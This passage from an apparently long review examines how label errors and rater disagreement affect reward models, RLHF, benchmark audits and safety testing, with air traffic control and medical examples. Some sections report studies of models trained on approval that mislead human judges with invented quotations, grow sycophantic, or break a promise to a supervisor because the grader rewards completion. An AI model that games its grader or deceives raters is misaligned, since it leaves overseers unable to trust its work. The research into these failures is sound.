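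Some of the flags may also come from how Pan and colleagues prepared the data. Their method scores one answer at a time, and their 321,600 examples from HH-RLHF are exactly twice the dataset's 160,800 training comparisons, so they probably split each comparison into a "chosen" answer and a "rejected" one. A bad answer that the rater preferred to a worse one would then count as good, and the program could flag it even though the rater was right.

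A low share of flagged labels doesn't prove quality either, because a model can learn errors that follow a pattern, which then go unflagged. According to *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), correcting a scoring bug in UltraFeedback changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples. People found the bug only by reading the data, months after the dataset's release. Pan and colleagues may have used a corrected version, but they treat the three datasets with few flags as reliable enough to serve as ground truth, and a low number of flags isn't enough evidence for that.

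Asking new raters is a more direct check. Wu recruited 50 people online, and they agreed with the HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The dataset's researchers had agreed with its annotators 63% of the time. If all disagreement came from independent mistakes, 63% agreement would mean that each person was right about 75% of the time. But Wu cites research that found raters' preferences diverged on more than 30% of examples, mostly for systematic reasons.

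Wu's participants didn't seem to hold their preferences very firmly. After some choices, they were shown the answer they had rejected, told they had selected it and asked why. They didn't object in 91% of these 200 trials. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it called Lucifer a planet. This doesn't show that 91% of the original choices were careless, because people may forget which of two unfamiliar texts they chose, or notice the swap and not bother to complain. By the end, 40% of participants had shown some awareness of the swaps.

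### Asking how much better

Raters can say how much better one answer is than another, as well as which one they prefer. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on seven-point ratings that run from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". Their model learns thresholds that divide the differences between two answers' scores into seven ranges, one for each rating. Earlier methods also used the strength of preference, but developers had to choose by hand how much a strong preference should count.

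On one standard benchmark, the new method made 282 errors, compared with 433 for plain Bradley–Terry. When it ranked the wrong answer first, that answer led by an average of 0.50, against 3.83 for Bradley–Terry. Afsharrad and colleagues present this as an 87% reduction in the severity of errors, but reward scores have no fixed unit. Their training penalises large thresholds, which probably shrinks correct leads too, so some of the reduction may only be a change of scale. Their best version had the highest average in seven of 12 comparisons with earlier methods that use strength.

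The method handled one kind of shared error well. When the researchers moved every label by one level, average benchmark scores barely changed, because the thresholds can move too. But the thresholds can't correct for raters who consistently prefer the wrong answer.

Strength ratings distinguish a mild 60–40 split from a sharp one, but this model treats sharp disagreement as strong evidence for the majority's choice. Suppose it has learned that "slightly better" covers leads from 0.5 to 1.5 and "significantly better" covers leads above 3. If 60% of raters call A slightly better and 40% call B slightly better, the best-fitting lead for A is about 0.2. If the raters keep the same preferences but all say "significantly better", the lead rises to 2.3. The model then predicts that about 0.5% of raters will call B significantly better, when 40% of them do.

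### Predicting the spread of opinion

Fang and colleagues give each answer a mean score r and a standard deviation s, which represents how much its value varies. The probability that a rater prefers A becomes

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A 60–40 split now requires the difference in means to be about a quarter of the combined spread. The difference could be 0.25 with a spread of 1, for a mild preference, or 2.5 with a spread of 10, for a deep division.

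Comparisons alone can't determine the scale, because multiplying all the means and standard deviations by ten leaves the probability of every comparison result unchanged. Fang and colleagues therefore add two "anchor" labels, which record whether each answer meets a low standard of quality and whether it meets a high one. They prove that the probabilities of meeting these two standards are enough to determine r and s. The anchors also supply some of the information about absolute quality that comparisons leave out.

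Without anchors, the new formula made little difference. A small Llama model trained on one dataset reached 73.2% accuracy on a standard benchmark with the new formula and 71.7% with plain Bradley–Terry. On another dataset, the new formula was slightly worse, at 78.7% against 79.4%. With anchors, accuracy rose to 78.4–82.1% on the first dataset and 79.9–83.8% on the second.

But the anchor labels came from another reward model or from language-model judges, and the plain Bradley–Terry model was trained without them. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra information in those labels. A fairer test would train both models with the same extra labels. Like soft labels, the spread also doesn't separate labellers' carelessness from differences in their values.

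### Cleaning the data

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) kept the plain Bradley–Terry formula and improved the data. In two stages, they collected 40 million comparisons and selected 26 million for training.

In the first stage, people checked comparisons under a strict protocol. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have code run before judging it. They could consult language models but had to make the final decision themselves. The researchers then looked for more comparisons like those the current reward model got wrong, and language models labelled these, guided by similar human-checked examples. After eight rounds, this stage had produced about a million comparisons. The second stage had no human labelling. Reward models from the first stage helped decide which of the remaining comparisons to keep and which to have a language model recheck.

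One of the resulting models, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 79.3 across seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model in their comparison, with 70 billion, averaged 73.8. The new model started from a newer language model, so better data may not explain the whole difference. But Liu and colleagues also compared several reward models built on the same 27-billion-parameter base, and those with modified loss functions all had lower averages than the original.

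Of the three approaches, cleaning the data has the best evidence for reducing mistakes, but it does much less to address disagreement over values. A filter that favours comparisons consistent with earlier labels will tend to remove minority opinions along with mistakes, and it will keep any mistakes that the first-stage checkers and models share.

### Why optimisation makes errors worse

Optimising against a reward model can do more damage than fine-tuning on the same faulty labels, because it selects for high-scoring answers, including those whose scores are too high.

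Even random errors in a reward model inflate the score of the answer it selects. If a language model writes 64 equally good answers and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 1, the winning answer will score about 2.3 points above average without being any better. Wu tested this kind of selection with reward models trained on deliberately swapped labels. For 200 prompts, each reward model selected its highest-scoring answer from up to 64, and a separate reward model trained on the original HH-RLHF labels scored the winners. When half of the training labels were swapped, choosing from more answers kept raising the corrupted model's own scores but brought no real improvement in the separate model's scores. Those separate scores measure agreement with the original labels, which are already doubtful.

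Errors that favour a particular kind of answer are worse, because training can make that kind much more common. RLHF usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the original model. The ideal result of this training is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(r / β)

Suppose raters wrongly prefer false reassurance to an accurate warning 60% of the time, and the original model reassures in 10% of cases. The reassuring answer then has a reward lead of 0.41, and training multiplies its odds by (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β), where β sets the penalty for departing from the original model. If β is 1, the share of reassuring answers rises to 14%. If β is 0.1, the odds grow 58-fold and the share rises to 87%. Fine-tuning on the answers raters chose would instead teach the model to reassure about 60% of the time.

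*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies when preference data tilts the reward in this way and makes a model agree with users uncritically. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. Four kinds of misleading language also became more common, including vague "weasel words" and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

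### Does training on approval mislead raters?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model with RLHF makes people worse at judging it. Thirty-five people judged answers to questions about long stories, with three minutes per answer, and ten students judged computer programs, with ten minutes per program. They approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' work after RLHF, but the work was hardly more likely to be correct.

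After training, people accepted 65.1% of wrong answers in one version of the story task, up from 41.0%, and 47.9% of wrong programs, up from 29.6%. The trained models invented more convincing quotations and wrote tangled programs that passed the few simple tests people tried. Raters spent about as much time as before, so laziness doesn't explain the increase.

However, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) found serious problems in the experiment's code. During training, the code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model received none of the story, so it could only score arguments on whether they sounded good.

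Chandna and colleagues repeated one version of the story task with a newer model and the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of correctness. When they used the newer model but again left out some of the text, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the lost learning, but perhaps not all of the original result. They didn't repeat the human study, and they accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead.

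The original result is therefore weak evidence about RLHF in general, but it may still be a useful warning for safety-critical work, where reward models can easily lack facts that matter. The drone prompts lacked such facts if the labelling program reacted to aircraft behind the drone. A reward model that can't check a triage recommendation against the patient's condition may also reward whichever explanation sounds best.

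### Models that learn to please the grader

A model may also learn the general strategy of working out what its grader wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

This is hard to test for, because a model that wants to please its grader and one that wants to do what its developers intend behave identically when the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the models believed by fine-tuning two copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and similar documents. They taught one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and taught the other the reverse.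 They then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The later version had broken the promise about as often before it read any documents, so the biggest change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. A model like this can behave very well under a good grader, but its honesty depends on what it predicts the grader will reward.

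The researchers found a similar trend with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership. Their preferences between other authorities changed little. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations, and a run with safety training might give different results. The documents described an automated grader, so the experiment doesn't show how a model would respond to a panel of doctors.

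If the same tendency carries over to human graders, student models would be less likely to outperform imperfect teachers. A model that tries to predict its grader would tend to reproduce every mistake it can predict. For example, it might have information showing that a hospital's triage rule is out of date but follow the rule anyway because the graders do. Those answers would earn full reward, so further training with the same graders would reinforce the behaviour.

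## Testing a model against labels that contain errors

A model can make fewer mistakes than the people who labelled its test data. Most of its apparent failures are then label errors, so its score is a poor measure of how often it actually fails.

### When labels are wrong more often than the model

Suppose a model chooses between two actions. Let f be the share of cases in which it chooses wrongly, and let e be the share of test labels that are wrong. If the two kinds of error are independent, the formula that Diochnos gives for noisy labels applies here too:

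measured failure rate = f(1 − e) + (1 − f)e = e + (1 − 2e)f

With 2% of labels wrong, this gives:

| True failure rate | Measured failure rate | Share of apparent failures that are label errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.96% | 67% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.10% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.01% | 99.5% |

The last two models differ tenfold in safety, but their measured rates differ by only 0.09 percentage points.

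Rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

f = (measured failure rate − e) / (1 − 2e)

This correction works only if developers know e very precisely. For the model that fails once in 1,000 cases, assuming an e of 2% gives the correct estimate, 0.10%. Assuming 1.9% doubles the estimate to 0.20%, and assuming 2.1% makes it slightly negative, which is impossible for a failure rate.

Developers would normally estimate e by asking experts to recheck some of the labels. If the experts recheck 1,000 and find 20 errors, the 95% interval for e is roughly 1.1% to 2.9%, about 20 times as wide as the gap between the two models. Narrowing the interval to ±0.05 percentage points would take about 300,000 rechecked labels, and a developer who had that many could test the model on them directly.

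Ranking the two models is easier if both are tested on the same cases, because the same wrong labels count against both. In 10,000 cases, wrong labels would give each model about 200 apparent failures, and the comparison would depend on the ten or so real failures. But a ranking doesn't show whether either model is safe enough to use.

A better use of experts' time is to recheck the cases where the model and the label disagree. For the model that fails once in 1,000 cases, a test of 10,000 would produce about 210 disagreements, about ten of them real failures.

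Rechecking only the cases where the model and the label disagree misses those where both are wrong. If their errors were independent, this would happen in about 1 in 50,000 cases, but a model trained on similar labels may have learned the same mistakes. The measured failure rate is f + e − 2s, where f is the model's true failure rate, e is the share of labels that are wrong, and s is the share of cases where both are wrong. If 2% of labels are wrong and the measured rate is 1%, the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 3%. Experts therefore also need to check a random sample of cases where the model and the label agree.

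### How many failure-free cases are enough

If a model fails with probability f on each independent case, its chance of getting through n cases without failing is (1 − f)^n. This chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/f, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After about 3,000 cases without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model fails less than once in 1,000 cases. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases. If the model fails once during the test, the number of cases needed to show a rate below one in 1,000 rises from about 3,000 to about 4,700.

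Label errors make a failure-free test almost impossible. With 2% of labels wrong, even a perfect model would have about 60 apparent failures in 3,000 cases. It would have an even chance of having none only if fewer than one label in 4,300 were wrong.

The rule of three also limits what experts can learn from checking cases where the model and the label agree. If they recheck 300 of these cases and find no errors, up to 1% of the rest could still be wrong.

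The 3,000 cases must be independent and of the kind the test is meant to cover. Successive decisions in one flight are closely related, so 3,000 decisions from 20 flights are much weaker evidence than 3,000 from separate flights. If difficult scenes make up 0.03% of driving, as in Waymo's logs, a random sample would need about ten million scenes to include 3,000 difficult ones.

### Scoring against annotators who contradict each other

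Some test labels contradict one another because annotators follow different conventions. In *Label Convergence*, Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2024) tried to estimate the best score a model could get against such labels. They studied object detection, in which a model draws a box around each object in a picture and names it. Two people had annotated each of 5,000 images from the LVIS dataset, and their labels often differed. For example, one person's box around a cupboard included the drawer and the other's didn't.

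Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst treated one person's boxes as correct and scored the other person's as if a model had drawn them. They used mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the right objects are found with few false detections. Over 1,000 random samples of 500 images, the average was 65.1, with a 95% interval from 62.6 to 67.5. One of the best models scored 66.8, so they concluded that the labels were limiting progress on LVIS more than the models were.

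They call this interval an upper bound, but it measures agreement between annotators, which a model can exceed. They accept that a model could do this by following the convention most annotators use. The interval is also for samples of 500 images. For all 5,000, it would probably be about a third as wide, from roughly 64.3 to 65.9, and the model would already score above it.

The comparison also favours models, because average precision rewards ranking the surest detections first, and people's boxes had no confidence scores to rank by. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst gave them all the same score. Still, the comparison is a useful warning against reading 66.8 as two thirds of the way to perfect performance.

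Contradictory labels don't explain every low score. On chest X-rays that three radiologists had each annotated, the best model scored 31.4, below the estimated limit of 44 to 50. This limit is less reliable because Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst inferred it from a statistical relationship between annotator agreement and model scores in other datasets.

### What audits of benchmarks have found

Benchmark builders often make a test harder by keeping only the examples that current models get wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) shows that this can fill the test with label errors. The evidence comes from ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test whose 50,000 validation images have been relabelled twice.

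According to the newer relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong, but the share was 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 of Guo's main classifiers got wrong. These figures imply that about 21% of the mislabelled images fell into this group, compared with 1.7% of the correctly labelled ones. Only 11% of the group were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, the kind of hard examples a benchmark builder would want.

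The relabelling is also uncertain. The estimated error rate in the older round was 15.7%, and for 14% of images the two rounds gave different results on whether the original label is right.

Published benchmarks have the same problem to different degrees. In ImageNet-Hard, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers. One annotator who checked ImageNet-A put its error rate at 10%, no higher than in ImageNet itself, possibly because people had selected clear pictures after the filtering. If a hospital built a hard triage test from its models' apparent failures, clinicians would need to check the labels in a similar way.

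Correcting the labels doesn't always change models' scores or rankings much. When Guo rescored models on the ImageNet part of ImageNet-Hard, the best model's accuracy changed by one percentage point and no model in the top ten moved more than two places. But Guo also cites an earlier audit of ten test sets, which found that label errors can change rankings. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a similar finding for tests in which models write database queries.

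Rankings are least reliable when the leading models have similar scores. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) examines tests in which a model chooses the intended meaning of a word, where about one point can separate the leading systems. A model that had memorised a few published labels could win by that margin. The paper suggests correcting the labels and checking whether the model's accuracy falls on the changed items, as it should if the model is repeating memorised errors.

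Language-model benchmarks also inherit errors from older datasets. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looks for suspicious questions with a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty. Of the questions it flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. Counting the two groups separately would be more useful, because a mislabelled question needs a new answer and a subjective one may need several.

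The number of errors an audit finds can depend heavily on who judges the labels. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) flagged 450 of the 8,552 test comparisons in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's preference dataset. One AI arbitrator confirmed 191 errors, but at least two of three arbitrators agreed on only 118, and all three on 38. Other language models disagreed with the human label on 73% to 83% of the confirmed errors, so they would have been marked wrong for choosing the answer the arbitrators thought was better. However, the arbitrators are also language models and may share the other models' preferences.

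Wrong labels can also penalise a model for correctly declining to answer. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) found unanswerable medical calculation questions that had an answer in the key, so a model that declined to answer them would have scored zero. Physicians agreed with the automated audit in all seven reviews reported for its first phase, which is encouraging but weak evidence that the audit is accurate. An audit that was wrong a third of the time would still have about a 6% chance of passing all seven.

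### Scoring air traffic instructions by consequence

Even when the labels are correct, a misheard altitude and a misheard greeting can lower a model's accuracy score by the same amount. In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) built an air traffic control test that gives more weight to dangerous mistakes. The model reads a controller's radio instruction and extracts the actions and their details, such as the aircraft's callsign, its new altitude and any condition on when to climb.

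Five controllers annotated 500 instructions from American and European recordings. On a subset they labelled independently, their Fleiss' kappa was 0.82 for the set of actions in each instruction. They then resolved their disagreements to produce the final labels.

Another survey asked 40 controllers in China, Singapore and India how serious it would be to miss or misunderstand each kind of information, from 0 to 10. Chang and colleagues turned the averages into weights:

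| Information | Average severity | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 8.82 | 1.0 |
| Runway | 8.82 | 1.0 |
| Callsign | 8.78 | 1.0 |
| Heading | 7.15 | 0.8 |
| Condition | 5.10 | 0.5 |
| Radio frequency | 3.90 | 0.4 |
| Speed | 2.55 | 0.4 |

Controllers disagreed much more about some items than others. The standard deviation was about 1.1 for callsigns but 2.5 for conditions, perhaps because that category includes both "after landing" and "at your discretion". The scores also depended on how the question was worded. Headings scored 7.15 as a piece of information, 5.40 as a type of instruction and 8.20 when the survey described a specific error.

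The main score drops steeply when a model misses anything important. If the model recognises the action but misses details that carry a share q of the total weight, it scores about 0.00001^q. Suppose an instruction includes a callsign, a heading, a frequency and the name of the next control unit, with a total weight of 2.4. Missing the frequency gives a score of 0.15, and missing the heading gives 0.02. A simple weighted average would give 0.83 and 0.67.

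Chang and colleagues tested eight models without examples. These are four of them, with F1 as the ordinary score:

| Model | F1 | Weighted average | Steep score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.737 | 0.774 | 0.541 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.647 | 0.667 | 0.338 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.634 | 0.719 | 0.431 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.308 | 0.290 | 0.109 |

Chang and colleagues conclude that ordinary scores overstate how reliable the models are. But F1 and the steep score are different scales, so comparing them is not straightforward. Weighting by severity alone raises GPT-5.4's score. When the researchers kept the steep formula but gave every detail the same weight, GPT-5.4 scored 0.530 instead of 0.541. The gap between F1 and the steep score therefore comes almost entirely from the penalty for leaving anything out, and the 40 controllers' ratings have very little effect on it.

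The size of the penalty also depends on the constant 0.00001. Chang and colleagues report that varying it by several orders of magnitude did not change the scores, which is hard to reconcile with their formula. Under the formula, raising the constant to 0.001 would raise the score for missing the frequency from 0.15 to 0.32.

Even so, the steep score correlated more strongly than F1 (0.68 against 0.44) with controllers' ratings of how well 200 model outputs preserved the meaning of the instruction. The two scores also rank models differently, with GPT-4o mini slightly ahead of Claude Haiku 4.5 on F1 but well behind on the steep score.

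Some apparent failures come from annotation conventions. The controllers labelled "turn left" and the heading after it as separate items. Models often combined them, and the scoring counted the heading as missing. GPT-5.4 had kept the heading number in 86 of 93 such cases. A prompt with rules and worked examples raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 0.487 to 0.707, and part of that gain must come from learning the format.

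Missing conditions are more worrying, because an aircraft that climbs immediately instead of after passing a waypoint could meet other traffic. About half of the actions on which models scored close to zero involved a missing condition.

### What risk-weighted fine-tuning changed

Chang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 2,035 instructions. They trained one version with the ordinary loss and another with a loss that gave more weight to words conveying critical information, such as altitudes and callsigns. The steep score was 0.515 with the ordinary loss and 0.686 with the weighted loss, and the share of headings extracted correctly rose from 20.8% to 67.7%.

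However, the weighted version made three passes through the data and the ordinary version only two. F1 also rose, from 0.700 to 0.772, which suggests that some of the improvement came from extra training. A fair test would give both versions the same number of passes.

In a second task, models judged whether a pilot had repeated an instruction correctly and how dangerous any mistake was. Chang and colleagues wrote 1,000 of these readbacks, most with deliberate errors, and graded them as correct, high, critical or extreme risk. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B's risk ratings from 24.4% to 93.6%. But the share of readbacks whose risk it underestimated also rose, from 3.1% to 8.0%, which the accuracy figure alone doesn't show.

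### Agreement about what an instruction says

The kappa of 0.82 shows that controllers agree about what a colleague said. They can recognise "descend flight level 240" as an instruction to change altitude. Nobody asked them whether the aircraft should have descended, turned or continued unchanged. To judge that, they would have needed to see the surrounding traffic. In Westin's experiments at Shannon, controllers who could see it often chose different solutions from one another and rejected about a quarter of their own solutions.

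The kappa is therefore somewhat reassuring for a developer who wants a model to transcribe instructions, but it is almost irrelevant if the model will issue instructions.

A shared rule can produce agreement even on risk ratings. The five annotators had a weighted kappa of 0.86 on the risk level of readbacks, using a classification that ties each type of error to a level. It rates a wrong speed or frequency as "high", for example. But when the survey asked the 40 controllers about errors in less critical values like these, 45% chose "high" and 50% chose "critical" or "extreme". A model that rated these errors as "critical" would score lower against the labels, even though many controllers would give the same rating.

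Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, describe researchers who classified violence on television and worked hard to make their annotators agree. They ended up with *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The annotators had applied the definition consistently, but few viewers would group the two programmes together.

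### Judging a whole performance

Experts can also judge a model's whole performance after watching it work for a while. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) adapted the basic course that the British air traffic company NATS gives its trainees. The course follows requirements from the national regulator. The researchers tested two programs in a simulator. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, and Falcon searches for efficient flight paths.

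Each program controlled traffic in three 30-minute exercises that its developers had not seen. Instructors wrote a report on every run and graded safety, controlling, planning and coordination on a four-point scale. A certified assessor then read the reports as a set and decided whether each skill was satisfactory. There was no fixed pass mark, so the assessor could overlook a small isolated slip but fail a program for repeated flaws in technique.

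In January 2025, Hawk failed in all four areas and Falcon passed only in coordination. Hawk's developers used the reports to improve it, for example by making it spot conflicts earlier. By August, Hawk passed in every area except safety.

Hawk failed on safety, although it never let two aircraft get too close and would have got full marks on a test that only counted losses of separation. The assessor recorded one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation. Trainees learn to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more, so a plan that depends on a later correction is unsafe even if the correction arrives in time.

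Looking at technique also gives more information from a short test. By the rule of three, 90 minutes without a loss of separation shows only that the rate is probably below two per hour, which is too high a limit to be useful for air traffic control. Seven flaws in technique during those 90 minutes are enough to show a problem.

Assessing whole performances also avoids some problems with single labels. An instructor can accept either of two good solutions and can see whether separate instructions work together. This would help in the earlier example, where two controllers each had a safe plan for drones A and B, but mixing their labels left the conflict unresolved.

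Instructors still disagree, though. Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors independently grade each of 19 runs by trainees and programs, and the average rank correlation between two instructors was 0.59. By a standard formula, the average grade from seven instructors would have a reliability of about 0.91, so it would be worth having more than one instructor grade each run in a real assessment. Instructors were about as consistent when grading programs as when grading people.

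Instructors may also share a preference for the methods they teach. Carvell et al. say that Hawk did better than Falcon on controlling because Hawk's techniques were easier to recognise. Familiar techniques may be safer because colleagues can predict them, but a good method could also lose marks for being unfamiliar.

### How many raters each case needs

A safety test that relies on opinions should give a similar result when different people do the rating. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated comparisons between a model that rated items just as people do and a slightly worse one. Even five to ten ratings per item were often too few to tell the models apart. When they used 1,000 items and scored models by how far their average ratings were from people's, they needed at least 25 raters per item.

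The best number of raters per item depends on the score used to compare models. When the score only counted which model came closer to the human ratings on each item, adding items helped more than adding raters. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) found that 1,000 ratings in total could be enough with a suitable score, but this almost always required more than ten raters per item.

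These simulations treated every rating as if it came from a new person. In practice, the same people rate many items, and some are consistently quicker to call a conversation unsafe. Suppose the share of conversations that raters call unsafe has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across raters. If the same five people rate everything, the choice of raters alone gives the average share a standard error of 6.7 points, however many conversations they read. With 40 people, the standard error falls to 2.4 points.

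Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, used Aroyo and colleagues' safety ratings of chatbot conversations to study how many ratings it takes to detect that one model is worse than another. They made one simulated model worse by randomly changing 30% of its ratings. Detecting the difference by accuracy against the majority label took 5,000 ratings, with 40 raters for each of 125 conversations. When they changed only 20%, even 50,000 ratings weren't enough for this measure, but a score that compared the full spread of ratings detected the difference with 2,500, using 100 raters for each of 25 conversations.

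The simulation drew raters at random separately for each model. If the same people rated both models, some of their rating habits would cancel out in the comparison, so these numbers may be too pessimistic for that case.

Other evidence favours rating more items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating a set of documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. But its data had only three ratings per item, so it couldn't test whether ten or 40 would help. Pandita and colleagues found that one rating per item was often best for a dataset of online comments with five raters each. The results looked similar when they cut the chatbot data to five raters, so the small number of raters may explain why one rating per item was often best.

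No single number of raters suits every safety test, and with a fixed number of ratings, more raters per case means fewer cases. Having 40 people rate each of the 3,000 cases that the rule of three requires would take 120,000 ratings, while 25 conversations are far too few to include rare dangers. A sensible compromise is to have a few experts check thousands of cases for failures, and a large panel rate a smaller sample to measure how much people disagree.

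## Alternatives to expert opinion: outcomes, written rules and AI labels

Adding raters doesn't help when they all make the same mistake. Developers can instead take the correct answer from what happened, from a written rule or from another AI model. Each removes some human error, but people still choose which outcome to measure, write the rule or instruct the model.

### Learning from outcomes

An outcome label records an event, so no expert has to judge the case. A model trained on outcomes can learn to use signs that experts overlook, because training doesn't penalise it for disagreeing with them.

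Pierson and colleagues tried this in 2021 with X-rays of arthritic knees. Radiologists grade these images for severity, but some groups of patients report more pain than others with the same grade. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the patients' own pain scores from the images. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* reports that they used 25,049 observations from 2,877 people for training and 11,320 from another 1,295 for validation. The researchers then measured how much of the difference in pain between racial groups remained after accounting for severity.

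The network's scores explained much more of the racial gap than the radiologists' grades did. The X-rays therefore contained signs of pain that the grades left out, and a model trained to copy the grades would have learned to leave them out too. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* uses the study as an example of an algorithm built to remedy a health disparity. Pain scores also contain errors, since people with the same damage may describe their pain differently.

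An outcome can also be the wrong thing to predict, even if it is recorded accurately. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a system that chose patients for extra care by predicting their healthcare costs. In the United States, these costs are often considerably lower for Black patients than for white patients with similar needs, so a model like this can unfairly put healthier white patients ahead of sicker Black ones.

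Their main example is a child abuse hotline, where workers decide which calls need a home visit. Existing models predict whether the authorities will later remove the child from the home. This outcome misses children who are at risk but whose families could manage with other help. The visit may also reduce the risk, so a successful visit can look unnecessary in the data.

### The selective-labels problem

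Often the outcome is visible only if the expert takes a particular action. Suppose 100 emergency patients have identical records. A doctor tests 20 of them and finds that 10 have had a heart attack, but nobody learns whether the other 80 did. The true rate among all 100 could be anywhere from 10% to 90%.

If the doctor chose those 20 because they looked grey and sweaty, which the record doesn't mention, the true rate is probably near the bottom of this range. If the doctor chose at random, it is probably around 50%. A model trained only on the tested patients learns 50% in both cases, and one that counts untested patients as healthy learns 10%. Either way, the data doesn't show which untested patients the doctor should have tested, and outcome labels were supposed to expose those mistakes.

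Statistical corrections for missing outcomes usually need some chance of seeing the outcome for every kind of patient. If some doctors order tests more readily than others, for example, their results can supply some of the missing outcomes, but not for a kind of patient that no doctor tests.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using the experts' decisions as labels for such cases. Hospital and hotline records usually contain only one expert's decision per case, so the researchers have to infer whether experts agree. They train a model to predict the decisions and estimate how much each expert's past choices influence each prediction. If a prediction is confident and doesn't depend on just one or two experts, they treat the experts as consistent and train on the expert decision. For other cases, they train on the outcome.

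In the hotline data, the method significantly improved precision for high-risk cases that the outcome label missed. But if experts never take the other action, no outcome can show that they were wrong, so the method relies on their judgment in the cases where a shared error would be hardest to find.

### Simulating the action not taken

A simulator can supply the outcome of the action that wasn't taken, because it can run the same situation again with a different action. For two drones approaching a crossing, a developer could simulate both "hold" and "decelerate" and use the one that keeps the drones safely apart as the label.

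Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, describe a program called Mallard that is designed to test its plans like this before it gives any instructions:

1. It plans the most efficient path for each aircraft, ignoring conflicts.
2. It simulates up to an hour of traffic under normal conditions, with different winds, with slow pilots and with 15 minutes of lost radio contact.
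3. If two aircraft come too close, it tries a strategy from a ranked list, such as moving them to parallel lanes.
4. It simulates the whole airspace again, in case the change has caused a conflict with a third aircraft, and backtracks if necessary.

Developers could use the same procedure to produce labels, although Mallard itself doesn't learn from them. This would be harder in ordinary airspace, because Mallard works with fixed GPS routes, which limit its options to a short list of lanes and altitudes. Without fixed routes, an aircraft could turn to any of 72 headings, spaced five degrees apart, or move to any of about 20 flight levels. For two aircraft, that makes more than 8,000 pairs of instructions to simulate.

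Simulation also doesn't settle which of several safe plans is best. The usual approach is to write a cost function, a formula that adds up factors such as delay and extra distance, and pick the plan with the lowest total. Kent and colleagues argue that a formula can capture firm limits such as sector boundaries, but that controllers' stylistic preferences are extremely hard to write down. Controllers expect standard traffic flows, tidy headings and manoeuvres that look natural. Optimisers often produce safe paths that look erratic to controllers and are awkward to explain over the radio. Mallard therefore takes its strategies from a list based on how expert controllers reason, so it still depends on human opinion about which solutions to try first.

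The simulator introduces a new source of error. If real pilots respond more slowly than the simulated ones, every label that depends on their timing may be wrong in the same way, and running more simulations won't reveal the error. The evidence for Mallard is also preliminary. UK controllers found its reasoning similar to their own, and it resolved conflicts in simplified scenarios.

### Rules that people can inspect

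A written rule gives consistent labels, but if the rule is wrong for some cases, the labels for those cases will be wrong too. This probably happened with the drone program's labels at the intersection. A rule's main advantage is that developers can check and revise it in ways that don't work for thousands of separate judgements.

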